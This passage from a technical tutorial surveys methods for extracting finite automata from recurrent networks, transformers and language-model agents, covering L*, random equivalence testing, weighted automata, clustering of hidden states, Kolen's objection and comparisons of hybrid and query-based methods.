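The table therefore never has more distinct rows than the smallest correct automaton has states. Each counterexample forces L* to add at least one state. If the smallest correct automaton has $n$ states, L* makes at most $n - 1$ wrong proposals before it finds the right one.

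In this sense, a state is a set of prefixes after which the network gives the same outputs for any continuation, and we can identify it without looking inside the network. The hand-built network in the first section had two hidden states that meant "odd". L* would represent both by a single state, because every continuation produces the same outputs from either one.

### Replacing the equivalence query with random tests

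We can answer a membership query by running the network on the string. An equivalence query covers infinitely many strings, and no finite number of runs can show that the network and an automaton agree on all of them, so in practice we need a substitute. Some methods search for counterexamples using hidden states or tests designed around the proposed automaton.

Angluin describes a simpler substitute, in which we draw random strings and compare how the network and the automaton classify each one. Any string on which they disagree serves as the counterexample. If they agree on all the strings drawn, we accept the automaton.

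The number of strings required depends on how much error we can tolerate. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest acceptable probability that the automaton and the network disagree on a random string, and let $\delta$ be the largest acceptable chance that the whole procedure ends with an automaton worse than that. An automaton with an error of at least $\epsilon$ survives one test with probability at most $1 - \epsilon$, and $q$ tests with probability at most $(1 - \epsilon)^q \leq e^{-\epsilon q}$. Suppose we test the $i$-th proposal on

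$q_i = \dfrac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\dfrac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$

strings, rounded up. The chance of wrongly accepting that proposal is then at most $\delta/2^i$. Added up over all proposals, however many there are, these chances come to at most $\delta$.

With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.01, testing the first proposal requires 530 random strings, the second 600 and the tenth 1,154. This takes little computation, and the number of strings does not depend on the size of the network or on how it works.

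Random tests would quickly expose the faulty network above. Almost every random string of 20 symbols has more than two 1s, and about half have an even number of them, so each test has roughly a 50% chance of revealing the fault. But the guarantee, like any fidelity score, applies only to strings drawn the same way as the test strings.

The guarantee also allows errors on rare strings, which may be the ones that matter. If a network accepts only strings without 0s, an automaton that rejects everything has a 99.95% chance of passing 530 tests on random 20-symbol strings, and the guarantee would still hold. Similarly, an automaton extracted from the password network could miss the password and still be well within a 1% error allowance.

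Finally, the bound does not ensure that L* will finish. If no finite automaton matches the network, new counterexamples can keep appearing and the automaton can keep growing.

### Networks that output numbers

L* in its original form needs a yes-or-no verdict, but many networks output a number, such as the probability of a string. A weighted automaton can represent functions of this kind. It has a vector of starting weights $\alpha_0$, a vector of final weights $\alpha_\infty$, and a matrix $M_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$. The value of a string $w$ with symbols $w_1, \dots, w_m$ is

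$f(w) = \alpha_0^{T} M_{w_1} M_{w_2} \cdots M_{w_m} \alpha_\infty$.

*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) extracts such an automaton from a table much like the one in L*. Each cell holds the network's output for a prefix followed by a suffix. The full, infinite table is called a Hankel matrix. A weighted automaton can compute the network's function exactly if and only if this matrix has finite rank, which means that every row is a weighted sum of rows from one finite set. The rank is the number of states in the smallest such automaton.

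Their method samples a few hundred prefixes and suffixes and fills a finite table $H$ by querying the network. For each symbol $\sigma$ it fills a second table $H_\sigma$, with $\sigma$ inserted between prefix and suffix. It then uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to approximate $H$ by a product $AB$ of two smaller matrices of a chosen rank $r$. The transition matrices are

$M_\sigma = A^{+} H_\sigma B^{+}$,

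where the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that may not have one. The starting weights come from the row for the empty prefix multiplied by $B^{+}$, and the final weights from $A^{+}$ multiplied by the column for the empty suffix.

The even-number-of-1s language shows how this works. Let the output be 1 for accepted strings and 0 for the rest, and use the empty string and 1 as both prefixes and suffixes. Then

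$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$

The rank is 2, and we can take both $A$ and $B$ to be the identity matrix, so $M_0 = H_0$ and $M_1 = H_1$. The starting and final weights are both (1, 0). A 0 leaves the vector unchanged and a 1 swaps its two entries, so this is the same two-state automaton as before.

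Ayache and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks trained on 48 synthetic datasets and two real ones, English verbs spelled out letter by letter and fuel readings from trucks. They compared each extracted automaton with its network by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts strings. The automaton's perplexity was close to the network's on all but two of the synthetic problems. In the cases they examined in detail, about 25 states were enough for nearly the best possible result.

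Perplexity makes the automata look somewhat better than they are, because the version used weights each string by its probability, so errors on unlikely strings have little effect on it. A second score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the automaton ranked the five most likely next symbols. About 70% of the problems scored above 0.8, but some scored much lower. On one problem the ratio of the two perplexities was 0.999, where 1 means they are equal, yet the best ranking score was 0.57. The automaton with the 0.999 ratio also gave 41% of the test strings a negative "probability". Such automata can also be hard to interpret, because many states can be active at once with different weights. Choosing a smaller rank gives a simpler automaton but usually a less accurate one.

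Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024), in *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages*, stay closer to the original algorithm. Their automata are deterministic, so only one state is active at a time. The main change is that two prefixes share a state whenever their rows are proportional, not only when they are equal. Suppose a model builds a string by adding a 0 with probability 1/4, adding a 1 with probability 1/4, or stopping with probability 1/2 at each step. The empty string has probability 1/2 and the string 0 has probability 1/8. Every entry in the row for 0 is a quarter of the matching entry for the empty string. L* therefore needs only one state, with 1/4 as the weight of the transition on 0, whereas requiring equal rows would create a new state for every string length.

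Some functions that a small weighted automaton can compute cannot be computed by any finite deterministic one. Suppose a model picks one of two differently biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly, with a fixed chance of stopping after each toss. Every row of its table is a weighted sum of two rows, one for each coin, so the rank is 2. But each toss changes how likely it is that the model picked the first coin, and therefore the probability of heads on the next toss. The table can then have infinitely many rows with no two proportional, which a finite deterministic automaton cannot reproduce.

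If a deterministic automaton exists, Pasti and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the smallest one exactly. Their bound on its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of states. The proof assumes exact replies to both kinds of query. A trained network's outputs are rarely exactly proportional, so in practice one would need to decide how close to proportional two rows must be to count as the same state.

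### Extracting Moore machines from transformers

The states in L* are just groups of prefixes, so L* can be used even on a transformer, which has no hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied a version of L* to small one-layer transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton in which each state has an output label from any finite set, so the label can be more informative than "accept" or "reject" and might list the symbols that can come next. The table works as before, with labels in its cells. Adriaensen and Maene also used the transformer's internal activations to find counterexamples, so their method is not purely behavioural.

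They trained three transformers on each of seven simple languages, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on strings of 100. The method recovered the intended machine from 19 of the 21 transformers, usually in a fraction of a second.

The results for the odd-number-of-1s language, which has the same two-state structure as the running example, show why recovering the intended machine can be misleading. The three transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the long test strings they were right only 46% of the time. Yet for two of them the method returned the correct two-state machine for the language, evidently because its search for counterexamples covered only strings short enough for the transformers to get right. For the third, the method kept adding states until it reached its 30-second limit. Adriaensen and Maene point out that exact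 algorithms like L* tolerate noise badly, since the automaton has to reproduce every error the network makes.

In another experiment, extraction showed why transformers failed, which the test score alone could not. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted strings. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, accuracy at the end of the long test strings fell to zero, but the extracted machine matched the transformers perfectly. This machine had a single state and accepted every string. A correct machine needs a second state, which it enters at the first 0 and never leaves, but the training strings contained no 0s, so the transformers could not have learned this from them.

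They also found that a common measure, sequence accuracy, can miss this kind of error. The measure counts a string as rejected as soon as the network marks one of its symbols as impossible, so the network's later predictions don't affect the score. A network can therefore score 100% even if it has learned a different language.

### Using a language model's own strings

A language model usually generates strings rather than classifying them. But at each step it gives every possible next symbol a probability, and developers often allow only the more likely ones. In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) define the model's language as all the strings it can produce under such a rule. For every prefix of a generated string, they record whether the string could have ended there and which symbols could have come next.

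These labels provide information that a set of accepted strings lacks. For example, a thousand strings of 1s fit both the language of strings without 0s and the language of all strings. One such string with labels distinguishes them, because the labels show whether a 0 could have followed. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that generated strings with these labels always contain enough information to identify the smallest automaton. But finding that automaton from random labelled strings is computationally infeasible in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and membership queries alone are not enough to find it efficiently.

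Their extension of L* therefore adds another kind of query, in which the model continues a given prefix. Suppose the model allows a 1 after some prefix but the automaton doesn't. The model can then complete the string, which gives a counterexample that the model accepts and the automaton rejects. If instead the automaton allows the 1 and the model doesn't, the automaton can be used to complete the string, which gives a counterexample that the automaton accepts and the model rejects.

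The strings used for testing also come from the model. Uniformly random strings might not distinguish a network that accepts only strings of 1s from an automaton that rejects everything. A language model for that language generates only strings of 1s, so the first test would show the difference. The guarantee still depends on how often the model generates each string, so testing can miss an error on a string the model almost never produces.

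Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the algorithm on transformers trained on eleven regular languages. It usually recovered the correct automaton from a modest number of labelled strings. Some transformers, including those trained on the odd-or-even task, had learned their language imperfectly, and the automata extracted from them helped find strings they got wrong. The next-symbol labels helped most in languages where a wrong symbol makes acceptance impossible, such as balanced brackets with a limit on nesting.

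### Automata from the records of AI agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Agents are slow to query and can act differently in the same situation, so researchers have begun to learn automata from records of past runs instead. This loses the main advantage of L*, which is that it can choose which strings to query. As Adriaensen and Maene note, finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled examples is NP-hard in general, so methods that learn from records usually rely on approximations.

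In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tries to gain administrator access to deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs of up to 20 steps on each of 12 machines. Raw commands and outputs vary too much to compare directly, so a language model first sorted them into categories, such as "found an exploitable file". An algorithm called Alergia then arranged the runs in a tree, in which two runs share a branch until they differ, and merged points from which the runs continued in similar ways. This applies the Myhill–Nerode idea, but compares how often each continuation occurs instead of whether it is accepted. The result is a Markov chain, an automaton whose transitions have probabilities.

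In the chain for one machine, the agent used a security weakness immediately after finding it in only 30% of cases. Otherwise it kept exploring, although it already had what it needed. For another machine, the researchers reduced a chain of 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest routes to success, which showed that the crucial step was reading the command history.

They also used the chains to guide weaker language models. When the guide followed the chain and suggested one action at a time, a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. A fixed summary of the most common successful route helped less, and a smaller model did slightly worse with it than with no help.

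The improvement shows that the chains contain useful information about how to do the task, but it does not measure how well they predict the original agent. Many of the probabilities in the 57-state chain must also be rough, because twenty runs of at most 20 steps give no more than 400 observations, or about seven per state. Since each chain describes the agent and the computer together, it may not apply to a different computer.

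*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests its automata on runs that were not used to build them. Across twelve public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states and replayed the new runs almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.997. This score shows that an automaton allows what agents actually do. An automaton that allowed every possible sequence of actions would score just as well, so one would also need to know how much each automaton rules out.

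## Building an automaton from hidden states

L* infers a network's states from its outputs. In a recurrent network we can also record the hidden vectors, but two of them are seldom identical, so treating each one as a state would give a huge and useless automaton. Instead, we divide the space of hidden vectors into regions and count each region as one state. This division is called a state partition, and internal methods differ mainly in how they choose it.

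### Cutting the space into cells

One of the earliest methods comes from Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. They noticed that the hidden vectors of trained networks tend to form clusters, and supposed that these clusters correspond to the states of an automaton. The hidden values in their networks lie between 0 and 1. The method works as follows:

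1. Cut the range of each hidden value into $q$ equal intervals. With $N$ hidden values, this gives $q^N$ cells.
2. Take the cell that contains the network's initial hidden vector as the starting state. A state is accepting if the network accepts at that point.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol, see which cell the new vector falls in, and record a transition to that cell.
4. If the cell is new, add it as a state and continue from the vector that reached it. If not, record only the transition.
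5. Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol, then minimise the automaton by merging states that no continuation can distinguish.

The hand-built network for the even-number-of-1s task has two hidden values, so $q = 2$ gives four cells. The network starts at (0, 0), where it accepts. A 0 leaves it there and a 1 takes it to (0, 1). From (0, 1), a 0 leads to (1, 0) and a 1 leads back to (0, 0). From (1, 0), a 0 leaves it there and a 1 leads to (0, 0). The search finds these three states and never reaches the fourth cell. The network rejects at both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both go to (1, 0) on a 0 and to (0, 0) on a 1, so minimisation merges them and leaves the two-state machine.

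A poor partition can produce an incorrect automaton. Suppose we divide the space using only the first hidden value. Then (0, 0) and (0, 1) share a cell, although the network accepts at (0, 0) and rejects at (0, 1). The method doesn't detect this conflict because it continues only from the first vector to reach each cell. Here that vector is (0, 0), and both symbols lead from it back to the same cell, so the method returns a one-state automaton that accepts every string.

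### Choosing the number of intervals

Omlin and Giles trained networks with eight hidden units on a language defined by a random ten-state automaton. They extracted automata with every $q$ from 2 to 10. Often several of these classified the whole training set correctly and still differed after minimisation. They therefore recommend trying $q = 2, 3, 4$ and so on, and keeping the first automaton that fits the training strings, which in their experiments was also the smallest. The table gives error rates on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols, averaged over 25 networks for each size of training set.

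| Training strings | Network | First automaton that fits | Other automata that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The chosen automaton makes fewer errors than the network it came from. On long strings, the network's hidden vectors drift until it misclassifies some of them. The automaton cannot drift, because it returns to exactly the same state each time. This makes it more accurate but less faithful to the network. The error rates imply that the two disagree on at least 4.5% of these strings in the first row and at least 13% in the third. Preferring the smallest automaton also assumes that the language is simple, but a network that has learned a messy approximation of a simple language may need a larger automaton to describe it.

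### Clustering the vectors

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden values. With $q = 2$ and 50 hidden values there are $2^{50}$ cells, about $10^{15}$, and with $q = 3$ there are about $7 \times 10^{23}$. The search visits only the cells containing states it reaches, but there can still be many of these. If a tight cluster of vectors lies across a cell boundary in ten of the 50 dimensions, it can occupy up to 1,024 cells.

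Clustering algorithms avoid fixed boundaries, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that they work better with many dimensions. The researcher runs the network on a set of strings, groups the resulting hidden vectors, and uses the recorded runs to determine the transitions between groups.

The most common clustering method is k-means. It places $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. To choose $k$, *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) takes the smallest value for which the automaton's classifications match the network's at a high rate on a validation set. This criterion measures fidelity to the network, whereas Omlin and Giles check their automata against the training labels.

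Density-based methods group vectors by how crowded they are instead. DBSCAN forms a cluster wherever enough vectors lie within a set radius of one another, then joins neighbouring clusters, so the result can have any shape. OPTICS is a variant that depends less on the radius. Mean shift moves its centres towards where the vectors are densest, and a "bandwidth" sets the size of the area used for each move. None of these methods requires choosing the number of clusters, $k$, in advance, but choosing a radius or bandwidth has much the same effect.

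Any clustering method can produce conflicts, in which the same symbol leads from one cluster to two others. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) extracts automata that write an output for each symbol they read, and it handles conflicts by splitting the cluster. It uses k-means because OPTICS and DBSCAN showed no clear advantage.

### Merging states in a tree

Another approach starts with too many states and merges them. Merrill and Tsilivis build a tree from recorded strings, as the Alergia algorithm does, but merge states only if their hidden vectors are close enough. They tested this on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small languages of 0s and 1s, and extracted faithful automata for all of them.

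A tree of this kind is useless if the inputs are real numbers, since two strings would almost never share a branch. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore divide the inputs into a few classes, such as negative and non-negative, and give each class one branch. Every state in the tree stores a box, which is the range of values seen there in each hidden dimension. Two states can merge if both accept or both reject, and if the centres of their boxes, $u$ and $v$, have a small cosine distance:

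$1 - \dfrac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$.

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita languages and on versions that replace the 0s and 1s with numbers between −10 and 10. Fidelity was 100% on all fourteen languages, with automata of at most four states. The new languages are an easy test, though, because each depends only on whether a number is above or below zero. With real data, finding suitable classes could be the hard part. If two recorded strings pass through the same classes but get different outputs, the researchers can tell that the classes are too coarse. Cosine distance also ignores the length of a vector, so if a network counted by increasing one hidden value, the method could merge the states for different counts.

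### Making the hidden states discrete

A quantised bottleneck network changes the original network so that its hidden states are discrete. *A2* (2019) attributes the method to Koul, who developed it for networks that choose actions. The bottleneck is a small network that learns to compress each hidden vector into a short code and to reconstruct the vector from that code. Each entry in the code can take only a few values. A second bottleneck does the same for the observations, which gives the automaton a finite alphabet. A code with ten entries of three possible values each allows at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states.

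Once both bottlenecks are in place, the modified network is itself a finite automaton, so reading off its transitions involves no further approximation. But if the compression loses information that affects the original network's outputs, the automaton will describe that network incorrectly.

Other researchers make the states discrete during the original training. Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth activation function with a step function whenever the network classified a string. Das and Mozer clustered the hidden states as the network learned, assuming that there are finitely many true states and that inaccurate weights blur them. It is easier to extract an automaton from such networks, but Omlin and Giles suspect that they may be harder to train. The approach also can't be applied to a network that someone else has already trained.

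### Kolen's objection

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued in 1993 that these methods can return automata that are illusions. Part of the argument concerns vectors that start close together and then separate:

1. Two hidden vectors represent the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input.
2. Extraction methods treat vectors as the same state because they lie in the same region.
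3. In some recurrent networks, nearby vectors move apart exponentially fast, although all of them stay within a bounded area.
4. In such a network, even a tiny region contains vectors with different futures, so no partition into regions gives genuine states.

An automaton extracted from a deterministic network can seem to choose its next state at random. Kolen demonstrated this with a network that had three hidden units and no input, and whose output was A or B depending on the sign of one unit. A thousand hidden vectors started within a ball of radius 0.01, all with output A. After 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread over the whole area in which the network's states settle.

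The rest of the argument concerns the observer's choice of regions:

1. A continuous system does not come already divided into states, so an observer has to divide it.
2. Different divisions of one system can produce descriptions that require different kinds of machine.
3. Nothing in the system itself makes one division the right one.
4. The kind of machine we extract therefore depends on the observer as well as the system.

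Kolen supports the second premise with the example of a dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. This gives runs such as rrrlll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. If we collect the runs from wheels of every speed, no finite automaton can accept exactly those runs, because it would have to store arbitrarily large counts. A context-free grammar, the kind that can describe matching brackets, is enough. If the observer adds a central region, c, the same wheels produce runs such as rrrccclll, with three nearly equal counts, and even a context-free grammar cannot describe them all. Kolen argues that "the researcher's bias" makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite automaton.

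### How much of the objection stands

The wheel is a poor model of a trained classifier. The unlimited counts arise only because Kolen pools wheels of every speed. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different runs, which a finite automaton can easily recognise. Unlike the wheel, a classifier also accepts or rejects every string, which limits the acceptable partitions. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two partitions that reproduce all of the network's decisions lead to the same automaton after minimisation.

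Omlin and Giles extracted different minimal automata from the same network, as Kolen's argument would predict. But two different minimal automata must disagree on some string, and running the network on that string shows which of them is wrong. The observer's choice of partition can therefore be tested, at least where it affects outputs. Kolen's argument is stronger when two partitions divide the network's hidden states differently but lead to the same minimal automaton, because the choice between them is harder to test.

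The argument about separating vectors is sound, but it applies only to networks whose hidden states diverge. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000 symbols, which would be surprising if their hidden states were diverging. Automata can also fail for a different reason. Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process. When a network has learned such a language, no division of its hidden state space into regions will work for strings of every length.

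Kolen exempts one use of extraction, in which an engineer trains a network only to find an automaton and then throws the network away. It doesn't matter then whether the automaton describes what happened inside the network.

### Do hidden states form clusters?

The clustering hypothesis is that hidden vectors with the same meaning lie close together. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested it on 59 regular languages whose smallest automata were known and had up to 12 states. They trained 1,416 networks of four types: simple recurrent networks with one of two activation functions, LSTMs, and GRUs. LSTMs and GRUs have gates that control what the network retains. They kept the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy. They then ran each network and the correct automaton side by side on 2,000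 strings of up to 15 symbols, and labelled each of the roughly 10,000 hidden vectors with the automaton's current state.

They used these labels to check whether flat boundaries separate the states. Logistic regression separated them perfectly in 1,235 networks (91%), and linear discriminant analysis did so in 1,003 (74%). But both methods need labels from the correct automaton, which nobody has in a real extraction. Separable states also don't have to form clusters, since two long, thin groups can lie side by side with a flat boundary between them.

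The researchers then ran clustering algorithms without the labels and measured how far each cluster mixed different states. If $p_s$ is the share of a cluster's vectors that belong to state $s$, and the automaton has $n$ states, the cluster's ambiguity is

$-\sum_s p_s \log_n p_s$.

A cluster scores 0 if all its vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. For a four-state automaton, a cluster split equally between two states scores 0.5. The table shows each network's average score, weighted by cluster size, and the number of networks in which every cluster scored 0.

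| Method | Average number of clusters | Average ambiguity | Networks with only pure clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, $k = n$ | 8.5 | 0.395 | 49 (4%) |
| k-means, $k = 2n$ | 16 | 0.200 | 209 (15%) |
| k-means, $k = 4n$ | 33 | 0.068 | 432 (32%) |
| k-means, $k = 8n$ | 67 | 0.018 | 783 (58%) |
| DBSCAN, best radius | 99 | 0.050 | 639 (47%) |
| OPTICS | 156 | 0.134 | 16 (1%) |
| Mean shift, 1/2 of default bandwidth | 37 | 0.073 | 373 (28%) |
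| Mean shift, 1/4 of default bandwidth | 136 | 0.011 | 1,296 (96%) |
| Mean shift, 1/8 of default bandwidth | 391 | 0.005 | 1,331 (99%) |

Using one cluster per state almost never works. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that the networks use more states than they need. The hand-built network, for example, has two "odd" vectors, one for when the last symbol was a 0 and one for when it was a 1. The researchers also set the weights of 95 networks by hand to encode the correct automaton, with a separate cluster for each transition, then added noise to the weights and trained the networks to perfect accuracy. All the clusters k-means found were pure in 4 of these networks with $k = n$, and in 90 with $k = 6n$. Extra clusters do no harm if they are pure, because minimisation can merge them. When the researchers built automata from some of the pure clusterings, minimisation gave the correct automaton.

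The near-perfect scores for mean shift are weak evidence of good clustering, because a cluster with one or two vectors is pure almost by definition. To save time, the researchers gave it only a quarter of the vectors, about 2,500, and at the smallest bandwidth it divided them into as many as 1,448 clusters. At the default bandwidth it produced too few clusters, 1.35 on average, with an ambiguity of 0.878.

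Even k-means with $k = 8n$ left impure clusters in 42% of the networks, and the worst ambiguity was 0.67. Results were best for GRUs, where at least three quarters of the networks had only pure clusters at this setting, and worst for simple networks with ReLU activation. The researchers suggest that this is because ReLU puts no upper limit on a hidden value, so the vectors have no fixed extremes to collect at. Clusters also became purer as networks became more accurate during training.

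Even a little mixing can matter a great deal in an automaton, because one wrong transition can put it in the wrong state for the rest of the string. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, only about 37% of 100-symbol strings would avoid an error. Muškardin and colleagues advise against relying on clustering alone in safety-critical applications. Their k-means settings also depended on $n$, the size of the correct automaton. Someone who does not know $n$ would have to choose $k$ another way, for instance by checking each candidate automaton against the network's outputs.

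## Queries and hidden states compared on the same networks

A method that reads an automaton off a fixed partition of hidden states cannot detect when a region is too large. L* can correct its mistakes, but only if it is given counterexamples. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, combines the two approaches by building the automaton with L* and using a partition of the hidden states only to search for counterexamples. Other researchers have since compared this hybrid with purely behavioural methods on the same networks, which shows how much the hidden states help.

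### How the hybrid works

L* first proposes an automaton, using the network to answer its membership queries. The hybrid then builds a second automaton from a coarse partition of the hidden states, with one state per region. It explores both automata together, starting from the shortest strings, and records which L* state corresponds to each region. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

- The L* automaton and the network classify the current string differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise the automaton.
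- Two strings reach the same region but different L* states. Because L* always proposes a minimal automaton, some continuation must lead to opposite verdicts from those two states. The hybrid adds it to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the L* automaton gets either one wrong, the hybrid has found a counterexample. If it gets both right, the region is too large, so the hybrid splits it and starts exploring again.

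For the hand-built network for the even-number-of-1s task, L* proposes the states Even and Odd. The partition starts as a single region. The empty string leads to the hidden state (0, 0) and to Even, while the string 1 leads to (0, 1) and to Odd, so one region corresponds to two L* states. The network and the L* automaton both accept the empty string and reject 1, so the partition needs correcting. If the hybrid splits it halfway between the two vectors, where the second hidden value is 0.5, the string 10 causes another conflict, because it leads to Odd but its hidden state, (1, 0), is on the same side of the boundary as (0, 0). A second split, where the first hidden value is 0.5, separates them. The exploration then finishes without a conflict, and the hybrid accepts the two-state automaton.

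Weiss and colleagues split regions with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary around one hidden vector and leave as much room as possible on either side. Each split after the first adds only one region, so the partition stays small even when the network has hundreds of hidden values. The first split cuts the space along the ten hidden values that differ most between the conflicting vectors, which gives up to 1,024 regions. When Weiss and colleagues later left out this first step and some extra test strings, the hybrid usually accepted the first automaton L* proposed, and fidelity dropped.

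### Why agreement is not proof

The hybrid runs the network on each string before passing it to L*, so every counterexample L* receives is genuine. A poor partition therefore cannot add false states to the final automaton.

However, a poor partition can hide a real difference. The faulty network described earlier handles strings with up to two 1s correctly and rejects all others. L* first proposes the two-state automaton. If the partition puts the hidden vectors for no 1s and for two 1s in the same region, the string 11 leads back to a region that the hybrid has already explored, and to the matching L* state, Even. The hybrid finds no conflict and stops exploring this path, so it never tests 1111. It accepts an automaton that disagrees with the network on nearly half of all long strings.

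Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network. In 54 extractions from networks trained on random languages, the hybrid recovered exactly the intended language 36 times, but it once accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. No procedure could give such a guarantee for every network, because the equivalence of a recurrent network and an automaton is undecidable in general. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud note this undecidability in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, citing *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

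### Balanced parentheses

The hybrid's advantage over random testing is clearest for balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them, such as a(b(c))d. No finite automaton can recognise this language at every depth, but one can recognise it up to a fixed depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on nearly 45,000 strings each, nested up to 11 deep, until both classified the whole training set correctly. They ran L* for 400 seconds on each network, searching for counterexamples either with the hybrid's partition or by drawing up to 1,000 random strings of each length.

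| Network | Search for counterexamples | Fidelity on the training set | Nesting depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hybrid | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hybrid | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

L* typically learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. The hybrid never took more than 14 seconds to find one, whereas random sampling took 232 seconds to find its third for the LSTM. Among random 20-symbol strings of 26 letters and two parentheses, only about one in 34,000 is balanced and nested at least three deep. An automaton that stops at depth 2 would therefore have almost perfect fidelity on random strings. The table shows a difference only because the training set contains so many nested strings.

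The older partition methods did worse. With up to 100 clusters, k-means produced automata that roughly followed the language to depth 3 but accepted some unbalanced strings. The researchers also split the range of every hidden value in two, as in Omlin and Giles's method with $q = 2$. On networks trained on random regular languages, this often gave over 60,000 states, and after 1,000 seconds the automata still lacked transitions needed to process nearly every string of 1,000 symbols.

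The methods differ less on easier languages, since a better search matters most when the strings that expose errors in the extracted automaton are rare. In later experiments by Weiss and colleagues, k-means did as well as the hybrid on GRUs trained on random five-state languages, and random strings alone were enough for L* to recover all seven Tomita languages.

### Wrong languages behind perfect scores

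The hybrid also found an unbalanced string the GRU accepted, although the network had made no mistakes in training. Another LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the hybrid found that the LSTM accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample other than the valid address the researchers had supplied at the start. K-means returned an automaton that rejected every string.

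This succeeded at finding errors, but not at extraction. After about three minutes, L* produced a 134-state automaton whose agreement with the network on the training set was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

### Testing without hidden states

*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) responded with a method that uses only the network's outputs. It also relies on L*, but uses the proposed automaton to choose test strings. Each test starts with a string that leads to a chosen state, continues with random symbols, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes some of the automaton's states. Together, the tests cover all the states. For balanced parentheses, a test that starts from the state for two open parentheses already contains a combination that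 random sampling seldom produces.

They trained networks to 100% accuracy on the Tomita languages and ran three versions of L* on each, with a limit of 500 seconds. The versions differed in how they searched for counterexamples. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

| Tomita language | Hybrid | Random strings | Guided tests |
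|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

In most cases, the hybrid returned the automaton for the language the network was supposed to learn. However, the guided tests found strings that the networks misclassified in every language except the fourth, so these small automata did not accurately describe the networks' behaviour.

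Muškardin and colleagues treat the number of states as a measure of accuracy, because L* adds states only in response to real counterexamples. This is reasonable but indirect, since the number of states doesn't measure how often each automaton agrees with its network on a common set of strings. An automaton with 3,945 states could still be wrong about many strings that L* never tried. Each row describes a single network, chosen as representative.

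In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers took an automaton that the hybrid had accepted for a balanced-parentheses network and searched for further counterexamples. Guided tests found the first in 4.6 seconds. A variant that favoured symbols leading to a different state (here, the parentheses) took 0.01 seconds. The hybrid had stopped after two counterexamples on this network, compared with ten on the GRU that Weiss and colleagues used, so its results vary a lot between networks.

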